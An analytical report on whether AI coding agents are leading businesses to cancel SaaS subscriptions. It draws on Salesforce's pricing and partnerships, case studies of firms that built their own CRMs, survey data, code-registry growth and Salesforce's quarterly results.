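A vendor that charges by result has to cover the cost of failed attempts. If an attempt costs 40 cents and every attempt succeeds, Salesforce keeps $1.60 of each $2, a margin of 80%. If half of the attempts fail, it pays for two attempts per success and its margin drops to 60%.

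The Next Web's *Salesforce is putting Claude at the centre of its products* reports that Salesforce expects to spend about $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026. That is less than 1% of the revenue it forecasts for its financial year, so the effect on company-wide margin is still small. But it equals a fifth of Agentforce's annual recurring revenue as of August, though part of the spending is for Salesforce's own employees.

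One way to control these costs is to own a model. In June Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose support agent runs on a model Fin developed for that purpose. Salesforce emphasised how many cases the model resolves. A higher success rate would also improve the margin, because failed attempts earn nothing. The purchase also protects Salesforce if customers replace support workers with Fin's agent, because Salesforce collects the fee for the agent. The deal has since closed, and Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that Salesforce also plans to buy Cresta, another customer service automation company, for $2.7 billion.

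### Letting customers build on the vendor's platform

In March 2026 Salesforce published an article warning businesses against vibe-coding their own customer-management software. According to Martin's *Why Vibe-Coded CRMs Are Not the End of Salesforce*, the article lists technical debt, security gaps, difficult integrations and the lack of a help desk. Those are real costs, but Salesforce also sells its own vibe-coding tool, Agentforce Vibes, so its objection is to customers building elsewhere.

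Other vendors have similar tools. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft added App Builder to its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, and ServiceNow introduced Build Agent, which writes applications that run on ServiceNow's platform.

Suppose a warehouse manager wants a page that lists late orders, and the company keeps its orders in Salesforce. A generator on the platform can write a page that reads the existing records and shows each employee only what that employee may already see. The manager doesn't need a new database or new access rules, which many home-made applications get wrong. But the page works only as long as the company keeps paying Salesforce. That dependence discourages the company from cancelling, and being able to generate such pages gives it less reason to buy a single-purpose tool from a rival.

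It can still reduce the number of seats the vendor sells. The company would pay $975 a month in Core seats for five employees who only look up order status. Salesforce also sells a $5 monthly licence for access to agents and a limited set of records, with a charge for each action. If that licence covers orders and each employee looks up 40 a month at 20 cents each, the company would pay $65 a month for all five. Salesforce would keep the customer but lose 93% of its revenue from these users.

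Customers may also prefer a general coding agent to the vendor's own. Salesforce is preparing for this with Headless 360, which lets programs use Salesforce's records and rules without opening its screens. A way to build on Salesforce from inside Claude Code is "coming soon," according to Salesforce's *Claudeforce* page. Anthropic would then supply the coding tool, while Salesforce would still hold the data and enforce the permissions.

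### Controlling access to the records

Outside agents and home-made applications reach a vendor's records through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can send to another. The vendor decides which commands to allow, how often a program may send them and what to charge for them.

Salesforce mostly presents this traffic as an opportunity. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August that agents' use of its applications through two such routes had risen sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). One route is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other programs. Use could have started from a very low level, and more traffic doesn't mean more revenue unless Salesforce charges for it.

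Salesforce charges for some of the calls that customers' own tools make to its systems. Its *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) prices the real-time service of Data 360, which combines a company's data from several systems, at 250,000 credits per million events, API calls and actions. That is $1,250 at list price, falling to $250 for the heaviest use. If ten home-made tools each made 1,000 such calls a day, the company would pay about $375 a month at list price, even if none of the tools' users had a seat. The Max edition will also include an allowance for Headless 360, which suggests that customers who exceed it will have to pay more.

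Vendors can hinder rival sellers more by limiting access to data than by charging for it. In May 2025 Salesforce restricted how programs read messages in its workplace chat product, Slack. New commercial apps from outside Slack's marketplace could fetch only 15 messages a minute, in a single request, so copying 100,000 messages would take more than four days. Applications that companies had built for their own use kept much higher limits, so the restriction hurt other AI sellers far more than customers who built for themselves. Glean, which sells a search tool that works across a company's applications, told its customers that changes to Slack's terms would make it harder to use their data with the AI product of their choice. Glean competes with Salesforce, but its customers had good reason to object because the messages belonged to them.

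A vendor that charges too much for access to customers' records may drive those customers away. A company with ten tools that depend on the same records has good reason to copy them into its own database once and stop paying for each call, and moving the records is the hardest part of leaving a vendor.

### Partnerships with AI companies

Salesforce and Anthropic announced a partnership called Claudeforce on 26 August 2026. According to Salesforce (2026), Claude is the default model in Slack, in Agentforce Vibes and in Agentforce Coworker, an assistant for employees. Salesforce calls Claude only "a reasoning model" in Atlas, the part of Agentforce that works out what an agent should do, so customers can presumably use others there. The Next Web describes Claude's role more broadly, as the default reasoning model across Agentforce and Slack.

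The partnership also makes Salesforce available inside Claude. A salesperson can ask Claude to prepare for a meeting or update a deal without opening Salesforce, and Claude can generate a dashboard of the salesperson's accounts. That dashboard comes close to an on-demand application, but it depends on Salesforce's records. Claude's changes to those records go through Salesforce, which applies the company's rules and permissions.

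Salesforce is working with several AI companies. Reuters (2025) reported deals with OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2025. On 2 December 2026 Salesforce introduced ChatGPTforce, a similar connection to ChatGPT, and Wheatley notes that it also has one for Microsoft's Copilot. If salespeople are going to work in an AI assistant anyway, Salesforce is better off when every popular assistant depends on its data.

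These partnerships protect vendors' control of the data and business rules, but do little to keep people using the vendors' own screens. A salesperson who spends the day in Claude may question the need for a Salesforce seat, and the employer may ask for a cheaper one. Nadella expected the business rules to move into AI agents. Salesforce is trying to keep them in its own system while giving up some control of what the user sees.

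Salesforce's stake in Anthropic, which The Next Web values at about $5 billion, would offset a little of any loss. Salesforce had $2.61 billion in investment gains in the quarter to July, largely from that stake, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand* (2026). Such one-time gains can help shareholders, but they don't replace annual subscription revenue.

### What customers have taken up

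Among vendors' responses, Salesforce's Agentforce has the clearest evidence of demand. Its annual recurring revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in the quarter ending in April to more than $1.5 billion in the next quarter. The second figure includes Slack's built-in assistant and Headless 360, so it doesn't show how many customers pay for agents alone or build applications on the platform. That $1.5 billion is only about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects this year. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reported in August that customers were still unsure whether their data was ready for agents.

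Salesforce then stopped publishing Agentforce's annual recurring revenue. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, reports that the company's 2 December results instead gave the number of completed tasks, which was 7.2 billion for the quarter, compared with a recalculated 4 billion for the previous one. If revenue had grown as fast as tasks, Agentforce's annual recurring revenue would have reached about $2.7 billion. But tasks already covered by a customer's seat or included credits bring in no extra revenue. Faisal points out that bundling makes revenue from agents harder to separate, and that dropping the figure doesn't prove that revenue fell.

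There is much less evidence for the other responses. The Claude connection was open only to selected pilot customers when Salesforce announced it, and ChatGPTforce is a few days old. Benioff says Salesforce has lengthened its contracts with customers of every size, which would delay cancellations, but Wheatley's report of his remarks includes no figures. The September editions will take time to affect revenue because existing customers can keep their old editions at the old prices.

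## Customers who built instead of buying

Some of Salesforce's smaller customers have already left for software they built themselves, so longer contracts come too late to keep them. In July 2026 The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* described several of them. 李, in *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, retells the report at length for a Chinese financial news site. At least five companies with 20 to 70 staff had ended contracts with Salesforce or HubSpot in the previous six months and built replacements with AI tools. They mainly gave up customer relationship management (CRM) software, which records a company's customers, its dealings with them and the sales it hopes to make.

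### Small companies that left Salesforce

Four of the companies gave their names and some figures.

| Company | What it replaced | How it built the replacement | Saving it reports | Running cost it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenleaf Management (property, about 55 staff) | Salesforce, plus the property programs Entrata and Yardi | Replit and Claude Code | About $100,000 a year | About $300 a month |
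| Seattle Seawolves (rugby club, 70 staff) | Salesforce and the ticketing system AXS | Claude Code, with four engineers over four months | About $100,000 | – |
| Hank AI (medical software, 24 staff) | Salesforce | Claude Code | $39,500 a year | $500 a year |
| Atonom (AI agents, 45 staff) | Salesforce | Lovable | $38,800 a year | $1,200 a year |

The figures for Hank AI and Atonom are forecasts. Each company dropped a $40,000-a-year Salesforce contract in January 2026, so by July each had gone only about six months without it. The other two replacements were about as new, and six months is too short to learn what the replacements will cost to maintain.

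These customers were paying for much more than they used. *Salesforce SMB Customers Switch to Vibe-Coded CRMs* (Semjonova, 2026) quotes Greenleaf's David Codrea as saying that Salesforce provides a lot of value but that his company was "only using a little piece of it". PYMNTS reports that Atonom's Gabe Larsen told The Information that nobody at Atonom used Salesforce to its full potential. CarboNet, a water treatment company with 65 staff, repeatedly customised Salesforce but couldn't get it to do what the company wanted, and then built its own program.

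A small company's CRM may be easy to replace, even though it is a system of record, which Klotz and Selland both consider well protected. A company with 45 employees may have one sales team and a few thousand contacts, which it can export in an afternoon. Some of these customers were also unusually well equipped to build. Hank AI and Atonom are technology companies, and the rugby club had four engineers, which is rare for a rugby club.

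Curative, a health insurer, is a larger case. Its chief executive, Fred Turner, said on a podcast in July that the company had cancelled a $600,000-a-year Salesforce contract after building a CRM in two months. Curative confirmed the cancellation to Business Insider, according to CRM Switch, a firm that advises companies on choosing CRMs, but nobody outside Curative has verified the price or the timeline. Martin reports that Turner called maintenance "one of the most challenging pieces" but still thought building was worthwhile for most businesses of a reasonable size.

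Martin also points out that Lovable, which sells the tool Atonom used, published Atonom's story in February, months before The Information did. Lovable wrote that Atonom had lost no functionality, then conceded that the new CRM lacks some of what Salesforce and HubSpot offer. Atonom itself sells AI agents, so it too benefits from a story about AI replacing old software.

### What the reported savings leave out

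Most of these savings are the difference between the price of a contract and the running cost of its replacement. Running costs of $500 or $1,200 a year almost certainly don't include anyone's wages.

Staff time matters most for the Seawolves. Four engineers working full-time for four months would put in about 2,560 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $256,000, or more than two and a half years of savings if the $100,000 is an annual figure. If they spent only a quarter of their time on the project, it would pay for itself in about eight months. The club's owner, Adrian Balfour, also said that revenue since the season began in March was up about 25% from a year earlier. Results on the field and ticket prices also affect a club's revenue, so little of that increase can safely be credited to the software.

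Hank AI's expected saving would pay for more work, 395 hours a year at the same rate, or about 33 hours a month. A CRM for 24 people may well need less than that, so Hank AI could still save money even though its forecast leaves out wages.

Counting some of the omitted costs could increase the builders' savings. According to 李, Greenleaf had employed one person full-time and paid an outside consultant to look after its Salesforce account. If the $100,000 leaves out their pay and Greenleaf no longer needs them, its true saving is larger. But if the same employee now looks after the new application, the $300 a month leaves out most of the application's cost. Bobby Mukherjee, who heads the IT consultancy Loka, told The Information that owning business software can cost up to four times its advertised price.

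These stories often cite a saving of 40% to 80%, but sources differ on which companies it describes. PYMNTS applies it to the five small companies, while 李 attributes it to a few of Loka's clients. 李's account fits better, since Hank AI and Atonom expected to cut the cost of their CRMs by 97% or more. Mukherjee himself usually advises clients to keep their existing applications and build on top of them.

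None of the four companies estimated the cost of failures in the software they built. If a CRM loses a sales enquiry, that may cost the company more than a month's subscription, and the company might not find out that the enquiry was lost.

### Sanofi and other large companies

The French drug company Sanofi, with about 75,000 employees, is trying something similar on a far larger scale. Its chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, told The Information that Sanofi was reducing its use of ServiceNow and building AI agents with Claude Code and Cursor for tasks such as handling reports of faulty equipment. The company wants to move 80% of the work that ServiceNow, other software and outsourcing companies now do, and to save at least $10 million a year.

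According to 李, Sanofi's 80% cut is a target and covers outsourced work as well as its use of ServiceNow, so part of the $10 million would come from outsourcing companies. PYMNTS overstates the threat to ServiceNow by describing this as an 80% cut in Sanofi's use of that vendor. Some of the money will also go to other vendors, because the new agents rely on software from Elementum, a startup, and on data held by Snowflake. Semjonova reports that Sanofi claims to have already saved millions of dollars this year. Frenehard said the change had met considerable resistance from his own team.

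Starbucks is at an earlier stage. Martin cites a report that the company is developing tools with AI to track stock and manage maintenance, which could replace some software it buys from Microsoft and IBM.

Other companies see no reason to leave. Engine, a business travel company with about 1,000 employees, has used Salesforce for almost ten years. One of its executives, Demetri Salvaggio, said it had no plans to move and estimated that moving would take at least a year. Martin notes that Anthropic, already a Workday customer, has been trying to hire Salesforce developers.

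The software community SaaStr did what Mukherjee recommends. It still keeps its records of every deal and contact in Salesforce, but AI agents now read and update them, and almost no employee logs in. SaaStr stresses that it did not build its own CRM.

### What Klarna did

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a customer replacing SaaS with AI, and much of the early coverage was wrong. CX Today's *Klarna CEO Tremendously Embarrassed by Salesforce Fallout Explains What Really Happened* traces the story to an investor call in August 2024, when chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said Klarna had shut down Salesforce. Klarna was already known for its enthusiasm about OpenAI's models, so people inferred that one of them had replaced Salesforce. Salesforce's Marc Benioff publicly asked how Klarna was tracking its customers and complying with the law.

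Klarna confirmed to Mitchell in December 2024 that it no longer used Workday or Salesforce's CRM (*Klarna Didn't Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI*, 2024). It had moved its personnel records to Deel, another SaaS vendor. It had replaced the CRM with a mixture of other vendors' products and its own software, though it wouldn't say which. It kept Slack, so it remained a Salesforce customer.

Siemiatkowski gave a fuller explanation on X in 2025, writing that Klarna's knowledge had become scattered across many SaaS products and that the company wanted to bring it together. ITPro's *No, I don't think it is the end of Salesforce* reports that Klarna had stopped using around 1,200 other services in the process. "We did not replace SaaS with an LLM," he wrote, meaning a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Klarna had built an internal system using Neo4j, a graph database, which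 stores records and the connections between them. According to The Stack's *Why Klarna chose graph DBs to shed SaaS*, Klarna used language models to build an application on top of that database that lets employees ask questions in ordinary language.

Klarna did build software with AI's help, but it replaced Workday with a competitor's product. It also dropped Salesforce before coding agents arrived in February 2025, so they can't have prompted that decision. The 1,200 services are hard to interpret, because a company that size may have had several products for the same job and could close some without replacing them.

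Siemiatkowski doubted that other companies would follow Klarna. He thought it much more likely that a few SaaS vendors, probably including Salesforce, would do the same and sell the result to everyone else.

### Products that companies decided not to buy

Lucid Software, which makes diagramming and planning tools, built an application called Archie (short for Account Research Copilot) without cancelling any subscriptions. Archie prepares Lucid's sales staff for meetings by combining sales records, figures on how customers use Lucid's products, and marketing material. Berger Cabral (2026) interviewed Ben Nelson, the product manager who built it, for *Build vs. buy in the age of AI*. Nelson had looked at products from Gong, ZoomInfo and a third vendor and found that they did 50% to 60% of what he wanted and couldn't be adapted closely enough to Lucid's data.

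Archie calls an AI model whenever someone uses it. During a pilot with 30 people, Nelson found that it cost hundreds of dollars a week. At $300 a week, for example, that would be about $520 a year per user, as much as many subscriptions cost. He then had to spend time comparing cheaper models.

The code also grew far beyond what Lucid's data team had reviewed. The original database queries came to about 50 lines, but the AI kept adding more as Nelson asked for features, until there were nearly 5,000 lines. He says nobody could have trusted the results if his team hadn't intervened, and he calls maintenance after a year of additions "the biggest unknown". Berger Cabral lists one person for a prototype, but a team of eight or more plus two engineering teams to run such a tool across a whole company.

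Nelson still thinks Archie was worth building because of its potential effect on sales. He would buy a product that met 80% of a need and consider building if the best available product met less than 60%. Airfocus, a Lucid company, published the interview on its blog. It sells product management software, so it had a reason to emphasize the difficulties of building.

The investment firm Point Nine built a search tool for its own information in 13 days. The tool has about 43,800 lines of code. Point Nine's *Some Learnings from Vibe Coding a Knowledge Hub in 13 Days* compares it to Glean, which the author understood wasn't available to smaller companies, so Glean probably didn't lose a sale. The tool draws its data from Gmail, Slack, Zendesk and other services, so it is useful only while Point Nine keeps using them.

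### A $120 subscription replaced in 20 minutes

The smallest case is also one of the best documented. *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a newsletter for software engineers, paid $120 a year for Shoutout, which displayed readers' testimonials on its website. Its author had used the service for four years and logged in about once a year. When he tried to get an invoice, the billing page was broken, and customer support sent him a link that didn't work either.

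The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes how he then asked OpenAI's Codex for a plan to move the testimonials into his own website's code. He changed the plan to keep them in a separate data file, corrected the layout when Codex got it wrong, then tested and published the page. He had finished by the time support sent a working link, two hours after his complaint.

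At $100 an hour, he would recover the cost of his time in a little over three months. His website already had hosting, and the page has no logins or customer records that could leak. He now asks an agent to add each new testimonial, then checks the result. He says this would put off someone who isn't a developer, and that he did the job partly for fun.

He was sceptical that AI would kill SaaS, and he still thinks Workday does a lot that a customer can't copy. Shoutout did nothing more for him once his testimonials were on the page. It had at least ten times as many features as he rebuilt, but none of them helped keep him as a customer. He blames its owners for leaving the billing fault unfixed since 2023, and he might never have looked for a replacement if the invoice had arrived.

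### Customers who went back

Surface Labs, a startup with two salespeople, had Claude build it a CRM in a weekend and was back on HubSpot within two weeks. Its chief executive, Saharsh Agrawal, described what happened in a post summarised by CRM Switch. A rule for assigning sales leads failed, and only the engineer who had built the CRM could fix it. He was busy, so one lead sat unassigned for three days. The company's other sales tools connected to HubSpot automatically but needed custom work to connect to the new CRM. Job candidates also lost interest when they heard the company had built its own CRM.

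Surface Labs had only two salespeople, so it can't have had much to save. A few hours of an engineer's time each month could easily cost more than two HubSpot seats. The usual cost comparisons don't include the loss of job candidates, but the loss makes sense because experience with HubSpot helps a salesperson get the next job.

Another startup built its own project tracker but went back to a commercial one after a few months. *What you can't vibe code* (Brikman, 2026) reproduces two posts by a woman whose sister works there. In March she wrote that her sister's colleague, who leads software testing and isn't a developer, had made a tracker far better than Jira, and that the company had dropped Jira, Trello and a similar product called Linear. In late July she reported that it had returned to Linear because maintaining the tool was taking staff away from their work. The story is second-hand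 and the startup is anonymous, but it covers more time than most success stories do, and it would have counted as a success itself in March.

Getting people to use a replacement can also take longer than building it. CRM Switch cites someone who replaced Monday.com in about two days of coding and then needed three weeks to move the team over.

Nobody knows how often customers return. CRM Switch, whose own business depends on companies buying CRMs, warns that people are more likely to post about a success than a quiet failure. In July, Todd Saunders, who runs the company Dalton Mills, asked on X whether anyone was really replacing a CRM this way and summarised more than 400 replies. A vocal minority said it had worked, usually in very small teams. Almost nobody claimed success with more than a handful of users, which would make Greenleaf and Curative exceptions.

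### What the surveys asked

Surveys reach more companies than these stories do. The four below are often quoted together, though they put different questions to different people.

| Survey | Who the percentage covers | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | People whose organisation regularly uses AI, from a sample of 1,719 in 97 countries | Their organisation decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build it with coding agents | 32% |
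| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 13,338 developers who build software in-house | They were replacing paid vendors | 18.6% |
| EY, April to May 2026 | US executives whose organisation invests in AI, from a sample of 534 | Their organisation has, or is piloting, a programme to develop its own software with AI | 87% |
| Retool, published February 2026 | 817 Retool customers and builders | Their team had replaced at least one SaaS tool with a custom one | 35% |

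**McKinsey** comes closest to measuring forgone purchases. Tinkoff and colleagues asked only people whose organisations use AI, who make up nearly nine in ten of the sample. If the others had skipped no purchases for this reason, the share for everyone would be about 28%. Respondents include employees at all levels, so some, such as middle managers, may not know what the rest of the company has turned down. Tinkoff and colleagues also weighted the results by each country's share of the world economy, so answers from large economies count for more.

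The gap between technology (41%) and the public and social sector (17%) is too wide to be chance, but the order of the sectors in between means little. Healthcare providers and insurers came second with 39%, based on only 47 people. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way.

Respondents whose companies profit most from AI were more likely to report skipping a purchase. Tinkoff and colleagues call respondents "high performers" if they credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and describe its value as significant. Nearly half of these 92 people reported skipping a purchase, compared with 31% of the rest. Skilled companies may be better at both profiting from AI and building software, so this doesn't mean that skipping purchases raised their profits.

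Stack Overflow's figure counts developers rather than organisations, and several of them could work for the same company. Malo and colleagues report that 77.3% of the in-house builders were writing small scripts and 63.0% were making tools for their team, with more than one answer allowed. The 18.6% who said they were replacing vendors come to about 2,500 people, who volunteered for the survey and may not be typical. Malo and colleagues propose 18.6% as a baseline and suggest checking in 2028 whether the share has risen.

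**EY**'s 87% is the largest figure but the weakest evidence about subscriptions, because EY (2026) combines companies that have fully deployed such a programme with those still testing one, and a company can do either without dropping any product. In the same poll, 76% said that off-the-shelf software no longer meets their organisation's needs, and 82% expected per-seat pricing to become less relevant in their industry within five years. These are opinions, and EY sells advice on AI. Its respondents were also very positive about AI in general, with 98% reporting a positive return on their investment in it.

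They were more cautious about their own software. Of them, 72% said problems with in-house, AI-built programs were slowing progress. About a third said that staff building things without the IT department's knowledge was a barrier, and similar shares named regulation and security.

**Retool** surveyed users of its own platform, according to *Build vs buy*, a post on its user forum. Retool (2026) announced that 35% of "enterprises" had replaced a SaaS tool, and PYMNTS repeats that wording. Companies that use a tool for building software are much more likely than others to have built some, so the 35% doesn't apply to businesses in general.

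The same company could count differently in each survey. Greenleaf cancelled a product it already had, so it might answer no to McKinsey, which asked about additional purchases. A developer there could still truthfully tell Stack Overflow that he was replacing a vendor. Lucid turned down products it had never bought, so it would count for McKinsey and probably not for Stack Overflow. EY would count both companies. The 18.6% and 32% figures therefore don't show that replacement is growing, or that three fifths of forgone purchases are cancellations.

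No survey measured how much money was involved. Suppose 100 companies each spend $1 million a year on software and 32 of them skip one purchase. At $5,000 per skipped purchase, vendors lose $160,000, or 0.16% of what the 100 companies spend. At $100,000 each, they lose 3.2%. McKinsey's result would be 32% in both cases. The loss would be smaller if some of the companies would not have bought the product anyway. National figures on software spending come closer to measuring the total.

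### How many of these applications were single-use

All the replacements described here are private tools that a company builds once and keeps using, rather than single-use applications. The CRMs have to keep customers' records for years, Sanofi's agents handle a steady flow of requests, and even the testimonials page will stay online until its owner takes it down. Companies have to look after these tools, which is why maintenance comes up in so many of the accounts.

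A tool built by Wade Foster, chief executive of the automation company Zapier, comes a little closer. CRM Switch reports that it runs every Saturday night and drafts 10 to 20 emails to important customers, which Foster approves on Sunday. He barely opens the tool, but he still uses it every week, and it works alongside a CRM instead of replacing one.

Brikman exempts software that people use once and throw away from his warning about maintenance. Yet the companies that talk about building their own software have mostly built the kind that needs maintaining. That may be partly because a cancelled $40,000 contract is more newsworthy than a disposable calculator. Some of the small scripts in the Stack Overflow survey probably ran only once, but many scripts have no user interface, and the survey figures don't show how long people kept them. A purchasing manager who has an assistant make a tool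 for one set of quotes cancels no contract and may not think of herself as having built software.

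## What spending, vendors' sales and share prices show

The purchasing manager's temporary tool does not appear in public records. But if many customers were replacing subscriptions with such tools, companies' software spending, vendors' sales growth and vendors' share prices should eventually change. The amount of new software would probably rise first, since customers have to build a replacement before they can cancel a subscription.

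### How much more software people are making

Malo and colleagues counted new packages, which are pieces of code that programmers publish for others to build on. The table shows average yearly growth on two of the registries that distribute them.

| Registry | Before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 39% | 19% | 123% |

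Growth picked up on both PyPI and crates.io after coding agents arrived in February 2025, but on PyPI it only returned to about its old pace. The timing also fits the agents' arrival only loosely. Malo and colleagues left out short-lived packages and fitted a trend that could change slope in February 2025, then repeated the fit for every month from August 2024 to August 2025. Growth sped up whichever month they used, but the best fit was August 2024 for PyPI, six months before the agents arrived, and August 2025 for crates.io, six months after. These were the first and last months they tried, so the real turning points may lie outside that range.

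Developers uploaded changes to GitHub 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Average annual growth had previously been 15%. In September 2026, Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million public commits that credited an AI tool, almost 20 times as many as in September 2025. Some of this increase may come from developers who have stopped deleting the credit.

Such credits are also a poor guide to which tools people use. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for several kinds of trace and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching only for Claude Code's own account would have found 3.3% of them. OpenAI's Codex left almost no trace in commits, yet it had the most pull requests (changes submitted for review) of any agent. Malo and colleagues credit Claude Code with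 87% of the AI commits they counted, but part of that lead must come from how consistently its commits are labelled with its name.

### More code, but few more users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens to the extra code by following more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

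The table shows the increase after the adoption of autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and of agents such as Claude Code that work alongside the developer.

| Output | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
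| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Developers tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could explain some of the increase. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for Docker, a tool that packages programs and doesn't use AI. Commits were 23% higher in the long run after developers adopted Docker, far less than the 109% for agents.

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, test it and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. Such a low value means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. They also estimate that, before any change, a 1% increase in one stage's output raises the next stage's output by 0.75%. If the amount of human work stays the same, a standard production function with these two values gives:

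*y* = (0.75 ÷ *x*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the factor by which one stage's output has grown, and *y* is the factor by which the next stage's output grows. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines of code, so the formula predicts 1.55 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Even with unlimited code, *y* can't exceed about 1.59. Applied at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, the formula predicts that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents have raised releases by more than that because they also take over some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests.

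Someone who builds a tool for her own office skips several of these stages. Nobody has to review or publish the manager's quotes calculator, so human work may limit private tools less than it limits commercial ones. Demirer and colleagues don't cover internal or enterprise software, so their results are better evidence about new competition among sellers than about customers who build their own tools.

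They also looked at whether new applications found users.

| Marketplace | New applications a month, earlier | New applications a month, latest | Share with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Rose from 18% to 31% |

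"Almost no users" means fewer than 10 ratings on the App Store, 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 on Chrome in an application's first three months. The new applications together did not attract more use than earlier ones had on any of the three marketplaces. Many may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data end in the first half of 2026.

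Some of the growth is in the kinds of apps that compete with small subscription tools. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* cites the research firm Appfigures, which counted 60% more App Store releases in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Productivity had become one of the five largest categories.

Even when people use the software they build with AI, it may not replace anything they were paying for. Suppose a company subscribes to 20 programs and its staff build 30 small tools with AI. If 28 of those tools do jobs that people used to do by hand or in a spreadsheet, the company has two and a half times as many programs but can cancel at most two of its subscriptions.

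### What US companies spend on software

The US national accounts divide companies' investment in software into three types: packaged, in-house and custom, which outside programmers write for one customer. Malo and colleagues report the shares for packaged and in-house software, and custom software makes up the rest.

| Type of software | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged software that companies buy | 46.3% | 49.6% |
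| Custom software from outside programmers | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Software that companies write in-house | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The in-house share fell and the packaged share rose, whereas the reverse should have happened if companies had begun to build on a large scale. Packaged software took most of its gain from outside programmers. If agents took business from any supplier in this period, contractors are therefore more likely to have lost it than SaaS vendors, although the shares could have changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

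The in-house figure can seriously understate growth in the software companies write for themselves. Nobody buys that software, so it has no price, and government statisticians value it by what companies pay their developers. Suppose a company pays ten developers $150,000 each to write software for its own use. The accounts record $1.5 million of investment, and they would record the same amount if agents let those ten people write three times as much. If the company dismissed two of them and the other eight wrote twice as much as all ten did before, recorded investment would fall to $1.2 million. If a purchasing manager makes a tool, it probably adds nothing to the figure, because she isn't a developer.

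The packaged share doesn't have this flaw, since companies pay a price for packaged software. It is better evidence that customers were still buying in 2025, though a vendor that raises its prices can gain share without selling more. The figures also stop too early to include the small companies that dropped Salesforce or HubSpot in 2026.

Employment at US software publishers has held up for longer. They had 652,900 employees in August 2026, less than 2% below the November 2022 peak. A collapse in sales would probably have led to large job cuts by then, but a slow loss of small customers might not have.

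### Which programs people install

Malo and colleagues also looked at installations through Homebrew, a free tool that many developers use to install programs on a Mac. Yearly installations of Postman, which developers use to test connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Installations of Notion, which companies use for notes and shared documents, rose from 6,140 to 60,782.

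AppFlowy, a free alternative to Notion, had only about 1,500 installations. Bruno, a free alternative to Postman, grew from almost none to 75,820, or 54% of Postman's figure. Bruno is older than ChatGPT, so coding agents can't have started its success, though they may have helped since.

These counts can miss lost sales because developers can install Postman without paying for it. A company that cancels 50 paid seats may still have staff who use the free version. Homebrew's counts also would not include a private tool that a company built to replace Postman or Bruno. Bruno's growth shows that developers will adopt a free alternative in large numbers, but Bruno is a product shared by many users rather than one built for a single customer.

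### Vendors' latest results

The table compares the results Salesforce reported on 2 December 2026 with those it reported a year earlier (Salesforce, 2025), with growth over the previous year in brackets. The 2026 contract figures come from *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026), in which the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 summarises the company's filing.

| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
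|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.3 billion (+9%) | $11.6 billion (+13%) |
| Subscription and support revenue | $9.7 billion (+10%) | $11.1 billion (+14%) |
| Signed contracts, revenue due within 12 months | $29.4 billion (+11%) | $33.6 billion (+14%) |
| Signed contracts, all future revenue | $59.5 billion (+12%) | $65.3 billion (+10%) |

Excluding Informatica, a data management company it had bought, Salesforce's revenue grew by 8% or 9% in the latest quarter, about the same as a year earlier. Informatica contributed $470 million of the quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Including that revenue makes growth seem to have sped up in a year when customers were expected to leave.

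Agentforce has grown far faster than the rest of Salesforce. Henriques and his co-authors put its annual recurring revenue at $1.5 billion by August, up from $100 million within 18 months of launch. The company's other products must therefore have grown more slowly than 8% or 9% on average. That could mean customers bought fewer seats or skipped some purchases, or simply that the market is mature.

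Salesforce forecast growth of 8% to 10% for the next quarter, down from 13%. Most of the drop is due to the timing of its Informatica purchase, which it completed in November 2025. The next quarter will be compared with a year-earlier quarter that already included Informatica for most of its length.

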